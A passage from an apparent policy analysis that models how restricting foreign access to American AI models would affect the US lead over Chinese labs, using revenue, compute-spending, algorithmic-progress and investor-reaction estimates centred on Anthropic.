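In 2025, investors were paying for most of both companies' computing, so losing customers would have done less damage then. Anthropic's revenue has since grown much faster than its costs. Its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

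Losing a third of revenue would set the US back about 0.6 months a year based on the 2025 share, or 1.7 months based on the 2026 share. The assumed c of 0.5 is between the two. If the 2026 share is the better guide, closing foreign access would shorten the US lead unless Chinese labs depend on American models for nearly half their progress.

But Anthropic could also draw on its savings. Rijo reports that it held $131.7 billion at the end of June, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. Sacra estimates that by the end of October its revenue was running at $80 billion a year, so losing a third would mean losing about $27 billion a year. Anthropic could replace that from savings for nearly five years if it needed the savings for nothing else.

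Anthropic does need its foreign customers. According to Sacra, it has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, half of it before 2031. That half is about $105 billion a year, not counting salaries, which is more than the company's entire revenue at the October rate. Anthropic can afford to lose foreign customers for a year or two, but it signed these contracts on the assumption that its sales would keep growing.

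### Algorithms and computing as sources of progress

The value of k depends on where progress comes from. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far fewer.

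That is a surprisingly small amount. Huawei's data center at Horinger, which has the capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips, could perform 10^26 operations in around five weeks, assuming 10^15 operations a second per H100 and 40% of maximum speed across the site. China has enough chips for a training run of that size, but its labs may lack the knowledge to get a frontier model out of it. However, a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, notes that "most" does not rule out the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more.

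If progress depends mostly on algorithms, an American lab that lost some of its chips might not slow down much. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress. On that guess, k would be roughly 0.2 to 0.4 if inventing algorithms required no chips. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to using computing more efficiently rather than using more of it.

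But labs need chips to find better algorithms, since they have to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements also do little for small models and become useful only in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A lab that tested the method only on small models might wrongly discard it.

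So k is probably above 0.2 and could well be above 0.4. If a third of revenue is lost and c is 0.5, the US loses 0.4 months a year when k is 0.2 and 1.2 months when k is 0.6. The result reverses within that range, so Kaplan's account does not settle whether closing foreign access would gain the US more time than it loses.

Some of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, which affects the Chinese side of the comparison. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of each year's published methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Answers from a stronger model are a kind of data, so this is a reason, though a weak one, to take a high value of *a* seriously. The largest training runs in the study were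 ten million times smaller than 10^26 operations and covered only pretraining, while labs mostly use distillation in later stages.

Those later stages can add a lot of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text after pretraining, but o3 scored 149 on Epoch AI's capability scale and GPT-4o scored 127, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. That 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress at the usual rate, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing, which is a reason to use a higher k. Chinese labs have also used Claude to write and grade practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which is a reason to use a higher a. Raising both makes the restriction more effective but also more expensive.

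### Computing freed by losing customers

The formula for the US loss leaves out the chips that a company with fewer customers could give to its researchers.

Let v be the share of computing that serves customers, and suppose that it falls in line with revenue. Losing a share f of revenue takes away f·c of the company's computing but also reduces the amount needed for customers by f·v. The computing left for research is then multiplied by:

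1 + f·(v − c)/(1 − v)

If v and c are equal, the two effects cancel, and researchers have as many chips as before. In the original first case, where half of computing serves customers and revenue pays for half of it, the US loss would fall from 1.0 months to zero.

Anthropic reports all its computing as a single expense, so v can't be calculated from its accounts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing. Its sample disclosure, which uses invented numbers, gives 66% to capabilities research. If research took two thirds and customers took the other third, losing a third of revenue would set the company back 0.4 months a year with c at 0.5, half the delay it would face without the chips freed by losing customers. With c at its 2026 level, the freed chips would hardly help and the delay would still be about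 1.7 months, because the company would lose far more computing than its former customers had been using.

Long contracts delay that loss. Almazora reports that Anthropic must pay for about 80% of the $518 billion of computing it had committed to by September, even if it doesn't use it. If the company suddenly lost its foreign customers, it would still have nearly all its chips and would have a third fewer requests to handle. Research computing would rise by a sixth, which at k = 0.4 would add 0.8 months of progress in the first year. Closing foreign access would then lengthen the lead in two ways for as long as the money lasted.

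Anthropic might save money instead. According to Sacra, the ratio of its revenue to its spending on computing fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. If Anthropic had fewer customers, that capacity would be an obvious thing to give up.

### How investors might react

Investors could withdraw more money than a restriction costs in its first year. Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. At the middle of that range, the sale would raise $59 billion. If losing foreign markets had led investors to value the company a third lower, the same shares would have raised about $20 billion less, in addition to the $27 billion in lost revenue.

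Some evidence suggests they would react more calmly. When news came out in October that Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed to about 45%, prediction markets lowered the company's expected value by only about 4% (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Mowshowitz thinks the reaction was small because people already knew the company had been through a difficult period. A permanent loss of foreign customers would be a much bigger surprise, even though Anthropic had warned of something like it. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible shareholders, Anthropic said that government actions could cause revenue losses (Business Standard 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*) and that new rules on serving customers linked to China could shrink its market (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*).

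The reaction would matter less to Google, which can fund its AI from advertising profits. OpenAI would be more exposed if it still depends on outside money as heavily as it did in 2025.

### What Chinese labs could do with the customers

The first formula also assumes that Chinese labs gain nothing from the customers American companies turn away. If they won a tenth of Anthropic's lost foreign revenue, they would gain $2.7 billion a year, more than twenty times DeepSeek's annualized revenue for the first seven months of 2026.

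That money helps a lab mostly to the extent that it buys computing. With k at 0.4, a 10% increase in Chinese research computing would add almost half a month of progress a year, which would cancel about half of the 0.9-month delay. But Chinese labs are short of chips. If a lab had to serve its new customers with chips taken from its researchers, and research computing fell by 5%, it would lose about a quarter of a month of progress a year.

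Open weights offer a way around that problem, because another company can supply the chips. Sacra notes that the American hosting firm Fireworks already offers Kimi K3 on computers in the United States. If Moonshot gets a share of such a host's sales, it earns money without using its own chips. It can spend that money on engineers and on experts who write training data, which would raise s, the share of the lost access that it makes up in other ways.

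Closing foreign access therefore helps the US less the longer it lasts. In the first year, Chinese labs have had little chance to replace what they lost, and American companies still have their chips and savings. With the figures above, the lead grows by 0.9 months from the Chinese delay and 0.8 from the freed computing. After a few years, Chinese labs might make up 70% of the loss instead of 40%, and Anthropic's savings might have run out, so that revenue again pays for 96% of its computing. The delay would then fall to less than half a month a year, the US loss would reach 1.7 months, and the lead would shrink by more than a month every year that the restriction continued.
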